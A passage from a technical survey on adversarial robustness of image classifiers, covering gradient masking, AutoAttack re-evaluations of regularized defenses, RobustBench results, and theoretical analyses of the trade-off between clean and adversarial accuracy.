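In linear classification, as the comparison with weight decay showed, an attacker with a separate budget for each input lowers every score y(w·x) by ε‖w‖_*. The norm therefore stays inside the loss ℓ, whose worst-case value is

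ℓ(y(w·x) − ε‖w‖_*)

The norm can move outside ℓ as a separate term only if ℓ is linear over the relevant range. If a linear classifier separates the training data with a margin greater than ε on every input, the quantity in brackets is always positive. Doubling w then doubles that quantity and lowers the logistic loss, so adversarial training favours larger weights, whereas weight decay favours smaller ones.

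No exact formula of this kind is known for deep networks, but adversarial training affects their scale in the same way. If a network classifies every training input correctly under all perturbations within the budget, doubling the last layer's weights and biases lowers the worst-case loss without moving the decision boundary. The same change would quadruple a penalty on the squared norm of the logits' Jacobian.

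## What regularized models score under strong attacks

Regularized models are particularly prone to gradient masking. Most attacks follow the model's gradients, and many regularizers shrink those gradients at the training inputs, whether or not the decision boundary moves. An attack can then miss adversarial examples within its perturbation budget, making the model look more robust than it is.

### How a penalty can mask the gradient

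A classifier with a single input value t is enough to show the effect. It predicts the positive class when its score is above zero, and a positive training input lies at t = 0. Compare two possible scores:

linear: 3 − 6t

curved: 3 + t − 28t³

Both scores equal 3 at t = 0, so they have the same loss there, 0.049. Both reach zero at t = 0.5, so they also have the same margin. But the slope at the training input is −6 for the linear score and 1 for the curved one. A penalty on the squared input gradient or the squared Jacobian is therefore 36 times smaller for the curved score, although that score is no more robust.

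With the curved score, the loss varies as follows:

| t | −0.6 | −0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.0002 | 0.052 | 0.049 | 0.045 | 0.076 | 0.693 | 2.53 |

Suppose the attacker's budget is 0.6. Any t between 0.5 and 0.6 causes an error. But near t = 0, the loss increases slightly as t decreases, so projected gradient descent with small steps moves to negative t and stalls near −0.11. The fast gradient sign method jumps to −0.6, where the loss is almost zero. Both attacks fail and the input counts as robust, although both would succeed against the linear score.

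Random starting points help the attack. In this example, any start to the right of 0.11, about 41% of the allowed range, leads to an error. The share may be far smaller for an image with thousands of values. This kind of masking is harder under CURE and LLR because both compare the network's behaviour at the training input with its behaviour some distance away.

Large logits can mask the gradient completely. When a network is very confident, its input gradient is tiny, and in the single-precision arithmetic that networks typically use, it rounds to zero once the gap between the top two logits passes about 100. The gradient's sign is then also zero, so the attack does not change the input. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero for almost every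 input value. Projected gradient descent was ineffective against the original network but worked much better after they divided the logits by a constant, which does not change the decision boundary.

### Warning signs

Several patterns in the results of attacks suggest gradient masking:

- An attack that uses no gradients finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- Perturbations made against a different network succeed more often than perturbations made against the network itself.
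- Accuracy stays high at a very large budget. If every pixel can change by half its range, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier should do better than chance.
- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- The result depends heavily on the attack's loss function or step size. Croce and Hein found some defenses for which the best step was 2ε, long enough to cross the whole budget. They suggest that an attack with such steps behaves more like a random search.

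A network can pass some of these checks and still have almost no robustness. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) proposed JARN, a regularizer that trains a classifier to have input gradients that resemble natural images. A small extra layer converts the gradient into an image, and a second network learns to distinguish that image from real training images. The classifier's penalty is large when the second network can tell them apart.

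Chan and colleagues reported that JARN kept 15.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step projected gradient descent with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Perturbations transferred from an adversarially trained network were much less effective and left accuracy at 76.7%, from which Chan and colleagues concluded that JARN does not rely on gradient masking. But accuracy under the direct attack was still falling by nearly half each time the number of steps doubled, from 50.0% after 5 steps to 27.6% after 10 and 15.5% after 20. When Croce and Hein ran a gradient attack with 100 steps, accuracy fell to 2.06%. The gradients did lead to errors, as the transfer test had suggested, but the original attack used too few steps.

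### What AutoAttack tests

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced, combines four attacks and needs no tuning for individual models. An input counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

- The first attack is projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving it resumes from the best point so far. This guards against a badly chosen step size.
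- The second runs the same procedure on a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, aiming at nine wrong classes in turn. This guards against masking by large logits.
- FAB is a minimum-distance attack. Like DeepFool, it uses a linear approximation of the boundary between the correct class and a rival. It works with the gradients of the logits, which can remain informative when the gradient of the loss has vanished.
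- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help, using only the model's output scores, for up to 5,000 queries. This can reveal errors that the gradients hide.

The second attack's basic loss, before the adjustment for a target class, is

−(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

where z_y is the logit of the correct class y. It becomes positive when the network makes an error. For logits of 10, 6 and 2 with the first class correct, it equals −4/8 = −0.5. If all three logits grow a hundredfold, it is still −0.5, whereas the cross-entropy loss falls from 0.018 to zero in computer arithmetic.

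The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Croce and Hein compared attacks on 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of projected gradient descent and 54.00% with the automatic step size. Adding the scale-free loss lowered it to 48.53%. In the most extreme case, a network's accuracy fell from 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack to 0.00% under the scale-free one.

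Croce and Hein re-tested 49 deterministic models with AutoAttack and measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. One re-tested network, with a claimed accuracy of 52.4%, had a discontinuous activation function, which makes gradients unreliable. Square Attack alone lowered its accuracy to 20.44%, below the result of any gradient attack, and all four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, now lists the network at 7.40%, after a further evaluation with more random restarts of Square Attack.

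### Which claims survived

The table compares claimed and re-tested accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. For comparison, it also includes standard adversarial training from Mądry and colleagues and TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the network's predictions for clean and perturbed inputs. Croce and Hein tested TRADES at a slightly smaller budget of 0.031.

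| Defense | Network | Clean | Claimed | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR | WideResNet-40-8 | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| CURE | WideResNet-28-10 | 83.11% | 41.4% | 38.50% |
| CURE | ResNet-18 | 80.41% | 36.3% | 33.70% |
| JARN | WideResNet-34-10 | 93.79% | 15.5% | 0.26% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Standard adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |

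LLR's claim survived in full. It was the one model for which AutoAttack did not improve on the original evaluation, in which Qin and colleagues had used 200 iterations and 180 restarts. CURE lost 2.6 to 2.9 points, about as much as standard adversarial training. Its original evaluation was therefore somewhat optimistic, but most of the robustness was real. (RobustBench labels the more accurate CURE network ResNet-18, but its clean accuracy matches the WideResNet in the original paper.)

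JARN was not as robust as claimed when Croce and Hein tested it. They had to retrain the network from the published code rather than test the original weights, but its clean accuracy was within 0.2 points of the original. They did not re-test a version that combines JARN with single-step adversarial training, for which Chan and colleagues had reported 46.7% accuracy under attack. Manifold regularization, another penalty from 2020, has a similar result on RobustBench, with 90.84% clean accuracy and 1.35% under AutoAttack.

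At the time, high clean accuracy was a reason to doubt a network's claimed robustness. Six of the deterministic networks that Croce and Hein re-tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had clean accuracies above 90%. Their claimed adversarial accuracies ranged from 15.5% to 68.7%, but none scored above 36.45% under AutoAttack.

### Current results

RobustBench reports accuracy under AutoAttack and, where a stronger attack exists, the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. Its maintainers also invite attacks designed for a particular defense. According to the paper *RobustBench*, inviting them helps prevent new defenses from being tailored too closely to AutoAttack.

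In April 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 network at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 was an adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% adversarial accuracy. In late 2020, the best entry on RobustBench had 91.10% clean accuracy and 65.87% adversarial accuracy. The record may have stood since 2024 partly because few people have submitted new models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's most recent model is from 2024.

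A variant of the top network scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%. It adds MeanSparse, which removes small variations in a network's features around their mean values. An attack that replaces MeanSparse's gradient with a more useful approximation lowers the variant's score to 73.10%, below that of the same network without MeanSparse. RobustBench lists a similar result on CIFAR-100, where MeanSparse raised a network's AutoAttack score from 42.67% to 44.78% and an adapted attack then lowered it to 42.25%.

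The top ImageNet model, which is based on a large Swin Transformer, also uses MeanSparse. According to Bunzel, it has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% under AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. If an adapted attack lowers the AutoAttack figure by as much as it did on the CIFAR data sets, the model's true accuracy under attack is closer to 59% or 60%. Even that is a large improvement over the adversarially trained ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested in 2020, which had 63.4% clean accuracy and 27.6% under AutoAttack at the same budget.

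### The gap to ordinary models

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 RobustBench models with that of ordinary models. For each year, the table shows the average clean accuracy of the robust models published that year and how many percentage points it was below the best accuracy an ordinary model had reached by then.

| Year | CIFAR-10, robust average | CIFAR-10, gap | ImageNet, robust average | ImageNet, gap |
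|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 87% | 12 points | 63% | 25 points |
| 2022 | 88% | 12 points | 73% | 18 points |
| 2023 | 93% | 6 points | 76% | 15 points |
| 2024 | 91% | 8 points | 77% | 14 points |

From 2019 to 2024, the gap shrank by about a third on CIFAR-10 and by almost half on ImageNet. These figures reflect differences between networks as well as the effect of robustness, since the best ordinary models often have larger or newer architectures and extra training data. When Bunzel matched each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, the average gap over all years was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

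Some recent adversarially trained networks lose much less clean accuracy. On RobustBench, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained one from 2023 has 92.44%, 2.3 points less, with 67.31% adversarial accuracy. However, its training included 20 million synthetic images, which might have improved the ordinary network as well.

Additional data did most to raise clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The leaderboard has several adversarially trained versions of one large network, WideResNet-70-16:

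| Added training images | Year | Clean | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic, from better diffusion models | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The last version did better than the one before it while using half as many images, which suggests that image quality matters as well as quantity. The training methods also differed, so the data may not explain the whole improvement.

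Larger networks helped too. In one project that added 1 million synthetic images, adversarial accuracy rose from 56.66% for a PreActResNet-18 to 64.20% for a WideResNet-70-16, and clean accuracy rose from 83.53% to 88.54%. An even larger network, WideResNet-106-16, raised adversarial accuracy by only 0.4 points more and did not improve clean accuracy.

Better training methods mainly improved adversarial accuracy. For WideResNet-34-10 without additional data, adversarial accuracy rose from 44.04% with the standard method of Mądry and colleagues to 58.04% with the best method from 2022. Clean accuracy fell from 87.14% to 85.32%. Regularizers contributed to this progress when researchers combined them with adversarial training, as in TRADES.

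Penalties that replace adversarial training rank much lower. LLR is 69th of the 99 entries for CIFAR-10 and CURE is 87th. Both entries date from 2019 and used no additional data, so their ranks do not show that they would still trail if researchers trained them the same way as the leaders.

On ImageNet, 29 of the 30 robust models in Bunzel's comparison used no additional training data, so the improvement must come mainly from architecture and training. Singh, Croce and Hein obtained the best results at the time with newer architectures and a training scheme that worked across them. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), at least seven of the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models in February 2025 were ConvNeXt or Swin networks, both recent architectures, or models built on them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer with a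 gradient penalty instead of adversarial training. It reached 51.6% at the same budget, about 10 points below the current leader.

### Comparing two regularizers fairly

Leaderboard rank is a poor guide to how well a regularizer works, because training data and network size can affect scores more than the choice of regularizer does. In Croce and Hein's results, LLR beats standard adversarial training by 8.8 points, but the networks and training settings differ. When Qin and colleagues used the same architecture for both methods, LLR's lead was 2.3 points. A fair comparison therefore needs the same architecture, training data (including any synthetic images), perturbation norm and perturbation budget.

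The attack must be strong enough for both models. AutoAttack is a reasonable minimum, but each regularizer should also be tested with an attack designed for its weaknesses, as the MeanSparse results show. Under a weaker attack, the model that masks its gradients more may score higher. The ranking of LLR and adversarial training, for example, reversed under the strongest attack. The number of test images also affects how precise the comparison is. An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 0.5 points with 10,000 images and 1.6 points with 1,000, before counting the variation between training runs.

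Testing each regularizer at a single strength is not enough either. The same λ can be weak for one penalty and strong for another, so using equal values does not make the comparison fair. Suppose regularizer A reaches 86% clean and 46% adversarial accuracy at its usual strength, and regularizer B reaches 82% and 49%. These two results do not show which is better. If a stronger setting of A gives 82% and 51%, A is better at that level of clean accuracy. Training models with each regularizer at many values of λ and plotting adversarial against clean accuracy shows whether one curve is always above the other or they cross.

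Results at a single penalty strength can mislead, as in Chan and colleagues' comparison of JARN with double backpropagation, which penalizes the squared input gradient. They reported double backpropagation at only one setting, where it had 95.7% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under a ten-step attack, and concluded that image-like gradients give more robustness than small ones. But its clean accuracy was slightly higher than the 95.0% of their unregularized network, which suggests that the penalty was weak. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a related penalty that lowered clean accuracy to 77.7%, and their network kept 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget.

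## Why clean accuracy falls, and when it need not

As a regularization penalty gets stronger, a network usually withstands more attacks but misclassifies more unaltered inputs. If this tradeoff is inherent to the task, no regularizer can avoid it. But it can also result from too little training data, a network that is too small, or a penalty that suppresses useful features along with vulnerable ones.

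### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) constructs a task in which robustness and accuracy unavoidably conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

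Now let an attacker change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. If the label is +1, the attacker lowers each weak feature by 0.06, which moves the mean of their average from 0.03 to −0.03, the value for the opposite label. The strong feature only moves from 1 to 0.94, so its sign survives. This gives the following accuracies:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
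| Best use of all features | 99.95% | 0.6% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has adversarial accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), which is 19δ here because p = 0.95. The limit is 19% at 99% clean accuracy and 76% at 96%.

Clean accuracy can fall because some attacked inputs are indistinguishable from clean inputs of the other class. After the attack, an input with label +1 and a correct strong feature looks like a clean input with label −1 and a wrong strong feature, so a classifier must give both the same label. These attacked inputs make up 95% of the positive class, while the matching clean inputs make up only 5% of the negative class, so adversarial accuracy can rise by at most 19 points for each point of clean error. More data cannot remove this limit, because it applies even to a classifier built with exact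 knowledge of the distribution.

Limiting the L2 norm of the weights does not improve robustness either. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, when η ≥ 4/√d and p ≤ 0.975, a support vector machine whose weight vector has L2 norm 1, trained on the ordinary loss, has over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% adversarial accuracy. With adversarial training, both accuracies equal p.

The failure comes from the choice of norm. If the weight vector has L2 length 1, spreading the weight evenly over the weak features gives the correct label an average score of η√d, or 3 in the example, while putting all the weight on the strong feature gives only 2p − 1 = 0.9. If the absolute weights must add up to 1, the weak features give just η = 0.03 and the strong feature still gives 0.9. An L1 penalty, the penalty given by the dual-norm rule for this attack, therefore favours the strong feature, which is the robust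 one.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training produced a robust model when they used only features that correlated fairly well with the label. Adding more weakly correlated features raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack in the same way as the perimeter theory of adversarial training:

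robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the error rate on clean inputs, and boundary error comes from correctly classified inputs within ε of the boundary.

In their example of a conflict, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label switches every ε. The Bayes classifier has no natural error, but every input is within ε of a switch, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts the same label has 50% natural error and no boundary, so its robust error is also 50%. If boundary error counts w times as much as natural error, the total is w for the Bayes classifier and ½ for the constant one, so the constant classifier is better once w exceeds ½.

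Training cannot minimize error counts directly, because they do not change smoothly with the weights. TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues derived from this split, minimizes two smooth losses instead:

loss(f(x), y) + β × max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the network's prediction at x. The first term rewards correct labels, and the second penalizes predictions that change within the attack budget, which pushes the boundary away from the data. Zhang and colleagues write the weight β as 1/λ, so a small λ means strong regularization.

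The second term does not contain the true label y, so it can be computed on unlabelled inputs, but it also rewards consistent predictions around inputs that the network misclassifies. At a large β, the constant classifier in the example with alternating labels would be an acceptable solution under TRADES.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of β with a small network on MNIST (ε = 0.1) and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.031, about 8/255):

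| β | MNIST, clean | MNIST, adversarial | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 94.8% | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 95.6% | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 95.7% | 81.7% | 50.6% |

On CIFAR-10, as β increases, adversarial accuracy improves less and less for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points and raises adversarial accuracy by 18, while raising it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2 points and raises adversarial accuracy by only 1. On MNIST, clean accuracy falls by a quarter of a point over the whole range of β. The attack was projected gradient descent with 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, so a stronger one would probably lower the adversarial figures.

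These curves show how β trades clean accuracy against robustness for a given network and training set. They don't show whether a different network or more data would give a better curve.

### How far apart image classes are

In both constructed examples, an attacker can make inputs of one class look like inputs of the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether this is possible in image data sets. For each image, they measured the L-infinity distance to the closest training image with a different label. If two images are more than 2ε apart, perturbing each by at most ε cannot make them identical.

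| Data set | Budget ε | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test to a training image | Training distance ÷ 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes. The distance calculations exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

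Yang and colleagues then prove that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect clean accuracy and perfect adversarial accuracy at budget r. This classifier assigns each input to the closest class. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. After a perturbation smaller than r, it is less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so its label stays the same. Dividing the distances by r gives scores that change by at most 1/r per unit of movement, so the scores need not be steep.

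Yang and colleagues conclude from this that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic. They acknowledge that the theorem covers every image a class could contain, whereas they measured only existing images. But they argue that close pairs must be rare, since the test sets contain none.

This argument is weak in high dimensions, as Tsipras and colleagues' example shows. If we draw 30,000 inputs of each label from their distribution with d = 10,000, every pair with opposite labels will almost certainly be more than 4 apart in L-infinity distance, because that distance is the largest of 10,001 differences and each weak feature has a standard deviation of 1. The attack budget is only 0.06, so this sample would pass the separation test more easily than any of the image data sets, although no classifier can be both accurate and robust on the distribution.

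A large separation therefore shows that some classifier could label a given set of images robustly, but not that it would work on new images or that training could find it. Yang and colleagues also report proof-of-concept networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the data sets, which suggests that networks can represent such classifiers. They leave open how to train such networks with existing methods.

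Human vision offers another argument that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that adversarial perturbations are usually too small for people to notice, so people are already both accurate and robust. But Tsipras and colleagues note that networks are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a network restricted to human-like features would lose that advantage. Human performance therefore cannot settle whether robustness requires giving up the last few points of accuracy.

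### Too little data

Even when a perfectly accurate and robust model exists, adversarial training on a small data set can make clean predictions worse. Raghunathan and colleagues show this in linear regression without noise. When a model has more weights than training points, many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and Raghunathan and colleagues assume that training finds the shortest one.

Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). The shortest weight vector that fits it is (0, 0, 1), which is wrong only in the first weight. Adding the input (1, 1, 0), with its correct output of 1, changes the shortest fitting vector to (0.5, 0.5, 1). This halves the error in the first weight but introduces an error in the second.

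Whether the extra input helps depends on how much inputs vary along each axis. If the variances along the first two axes are 1 and 10, adding the correctly labelled input raises the mean squared error on new inputs from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. The harm disappears once the training inputs span all directions, because the true weights are then the only ones that fit.

Adversarial training adds perturbed inputs in a similar way, so by this account it should reduce clean accuracy less as the data set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10, where the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed with more labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues, however, had earlier found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it only as the data set grew. Both patterns could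 occur if the loss in clean accuracy first grows and then shrinks as data is added, and an ordinary benchmark may be too small to show the eventual loss.

Unlabelled data can also reduce the drop in clean accuracy. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels additional inputs, and a second model then trains on them to be robust. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) tested this on a simple regression problem whose true function is a staircase. Ordinary training found the overall slope from a few points, while robust training fitted the flat steps around those points and did worse elsewhere. Robust self-training mostly removed the difference. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that it does not increase clean error in noiseless linear regression. On CIFAR-10, robust self-training improved both clean and adversarial accuracy over standard adversarial training at every training-set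 size.

Yang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show how much of the problem lies in generalizing to new images. The attack was projected gradient descent with ten steps and a budget of 0.031:

| Training | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Adversarial, training images | Adversarial, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 93.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 94.9% | 80.7% | 25.3% | 21.3% |
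| Adversarial training | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 98.9% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

The adversarially trained network is almost perfectly accurate on its training images and withstands over 93% of attacks on them. It is therefore large enough to be both accurate and robust there, but it loses most of its robustness and some of its accuracy on new images.

Dropout, which discourages overfitting, can improve both clean and adversarial accuracy. On SVHN, adding it to TRADES with β = 3 raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and adversarial accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 83.5% to 85.2% but slightly lowered its adversarial accuracy.

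A larger network can also prevent the drop in clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared a small convolutional network with a larger one on MNIST at ε = 0.1. TRADES with β = 6 lowered the small network's clean test accuracy from 99.2% to 97.5%. Its accuracy on the training images was also only 97.5%, so it could not fit even those. The larger network had 99.5% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 99.6% with TRADES, which also raised its adversarial accuracy from 86.0% to 98.7%.

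### How far the robust boundary moves

If neither data nor network size is a limit, the remaining loss of clean accuracy depends on how far the best robust classifier is from the Bayes classifier. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds this distance for two-class problems in which the classifier can be any region of input space.

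Their measure of geometric accuracy is the Hausdorff distance between the regions that the two classifiers assign to label 1. It is the farthest that any point of one region lies from the other region, within a bounded part of input space. A small value means that the two regions nearly coincide everywhere, including in places where few inputs fall. For a fixed data distribution, the distance is at most

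- a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth
- a constant times √ε if the boundary can have corners but satisfies a Lipschitz condition, which rules out features such as cusps.

The square root comes from corners in the boundary. Rounding off a corner at scale r shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which reduces errors under attack in proportion to εr. It also mislabels an area of about r². Near the boundary the two labels are almost equally likely, with a difference proportional to r, so the added ordinary error is about r³. Balancing εr against r³ makes the best r proportional to √ε. A smooth edge moves only in proportion to ε, as in the earlier disc example.

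The loss of clean accuracy can be much smaller than these distances suggest. As with the disc, moving a smooth boundary by s increases ordinary error by at most order s², or order ε² when s is of order ε. Halving a small budget ε would therefore cut this bound to a quarter.

The theorem requires the density of each label to vary continuously, with some data everywhere. The difference between the densities must also grow at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary, which rules out a wide band where both labels are equally likely. Under these conditions, both labels occur close to the boundary. Yang and colleagues assume the opposite, that the classes are separated, so the two theorems cover different kinds of data.

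Morris and colleagues describe Tsipras and colleagues' example as a conflict for linear classifiers, although the proof covers every classifier. The results are still compatible because the example's strong feature takes only two values and so has no density, which puts the example outside the new theorem. The conflict also requires a perturbation budget of at least 2η. With a budget of ε = 0.003 instead of 0.06, the average of the weak features would keep 99.65% adversarial accuracy.

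The bound is currently of little use for images. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order ε^(1/(d+2)), which is 0.999 for ε = 0.03 and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, so the new rates are a large improvement. But the constant for smooth boundaries can still grow in proportion to d, and dε is about 92 for such an image. A version for finite training sets needs roughly ε^(−1.5d) samples or more, which is 10¹⁵ for ten dimensions and ε = 0.1. It also assumes that both labels occur throughout the input domain, which is implausible for photographs.

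### Which attacked directions cost accuracy

A classifier can be defended against attacks along some directions with little loss of clean accuracy. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) studied linear classifiers on normally distributed inputs, with labels that depend on the input's component along one true direction, plus noise. The attacker has a larger budget in some directions than in others. They derived exact formulas for the natural and boundary errors as the number of inputs n and the dimension d grow together at a fixed ratio.

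The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy can depend on which features the attacker can change. Suppose the label is the sign of x₁ and x₂ is irrelevant, but a classifier trained on limited data gives some weight to both, with the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. An attacker who can change only x₂ by ε shifts the score by ε|w₂|. Adversarial training can remove this vulnerability by setting w₂ to zero, which also makes the classifier more accurate. An attacker who can change only x₁ by ε shifts the score by ε|w₁|. The classifier can reduce this shift relative to the rest of the score only by relying less on x₁, the only feature that determines the label.

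In the model studied by Tanner and colleagues, the effect on clean accuracy also depends on the direction in which the attack is strongest. If that direction is orthogonal to the true one, strong enough adversarial training brings boundary error to zero without reducing clean accuracy. When the attack is strongest along the true direction, reducing boundary error increases natural error, and an intermediate strength of adversarial training is best.

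The trade-off also requires features that differ. If all features have the same variance and are equally exposed to attack, the strength of adversarial training changes natural and boundary error by an amount that shrinks in proportion to d/n, so with abundant data it neither helps nor harms. If two groups of features are equally useful but one is less robust, protecting the less robust group lowers boundary error and raises natural error, even with unlimited data. Protecting all features equally worked well in the model because the less robust features respond most to it.

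### Telling the causes apart

These results suggest ways to find out why a particular network has lost accuracy. The loss here is the gap in clean accuracy between a regularized network and an ordinary one of the same size, trained on the same data.

| Main cause | With much more data | With a larger network | With a different method at equal adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict in the task | Cost levels off above zero | Cost levels off above zero | No method removes the cost |
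| Too little data | Cost shrinks towards zero | Cost may remain | Methods that overfit less cost less |
| Network too small | Cost remains | Cost shrinks, and accuracy on training images rises | Cost may vary between methods |
| Indiscriminate penalty | Cost remains | Cost may remain | A better-matched method costs less |

Accuracy on the training images helps separate these cases. If it is low, either the network is too small or the penalty is too restrictive. Training a larger network with the same penalty can show which. If training accuracy is high both with and without attacks, the problem is generalization. The task could still contain a conflict, however, because a large network could memorize a sample from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution.

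The gradient penalty in Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison fits the description of an indiscriminate penalty. Its network lost 5 points of clean accuracy on the training images, where adversarial training lost almost nothing, and had lower clean and adversarial accuracy on the test images. Yet its outputs were nearly as smooth. The steepest change in the outputs within the perturbation budget averaged 28.5 for the gradient penalty and 26.2 for adversarial training. Similar smoothness with half the adversarial accuracy suggests that the penalty shrank the gaps between the outputs along with their slopes. Yang and colleagues tested only one version of the penalty, and the ImageNet results of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues show that a gradient penalty can do much better.

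The penalty must have moved the decision boundary as well as shrinking the logits, because smaller logits alone cannot explain the lower clean accuracy. It could have done this by suppressing a feature that a minority of inputs depend on.

The evidence suggests that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 mainly because there is too little training data. The network fits its training images even under attack, and adding synthetic images greatly improved the RobustBench results. One could test this further by training ordinary and robust networks of several sizes on increasing amounts of the same data. The remaining gap in clean accuracy would be evidence of a conflict between accuracy and robustness in the task itself only if it levelled off instead of closing.

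## How the size of a perturbation relates to its detectability

A regularizer that widens margins forces attackers to use larger perturbations, but this makes attacks easier to detect only if detectors respond to size. A detector cannot measure a perturbation directly because it has no access to the original input. It can only check whether an input, or the network's response to it, is unusual compared with clean data. A large perturbation that resembles the ordinary differences between images can therefore be harder to detect than a small one that does not.

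### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many dimensions the data around a point seem to fill. In m dimensions, the volume of a ball grows in proportion to the m-th power of its radius. If doubling the radius around an input captures four times as many data points, the LID there is therefore 2. The usual estimate uses the distances r₁, …, r_k from the input to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order:

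LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k)]

For neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the logarithms are −1.39, −0.69 and 0. Their average is −0.69, so the LID is about 1.44. For distances of 3, 3.5 and 4, the average is −0.14 and the LID is about 7.1. The second estimate is higher because the neighbours are at nearly equal distances, which is typical of high-dimensional data. Multiplying every distance by the same factor leaves the LID unchanged, so it does not measure how far away the neighbours are.

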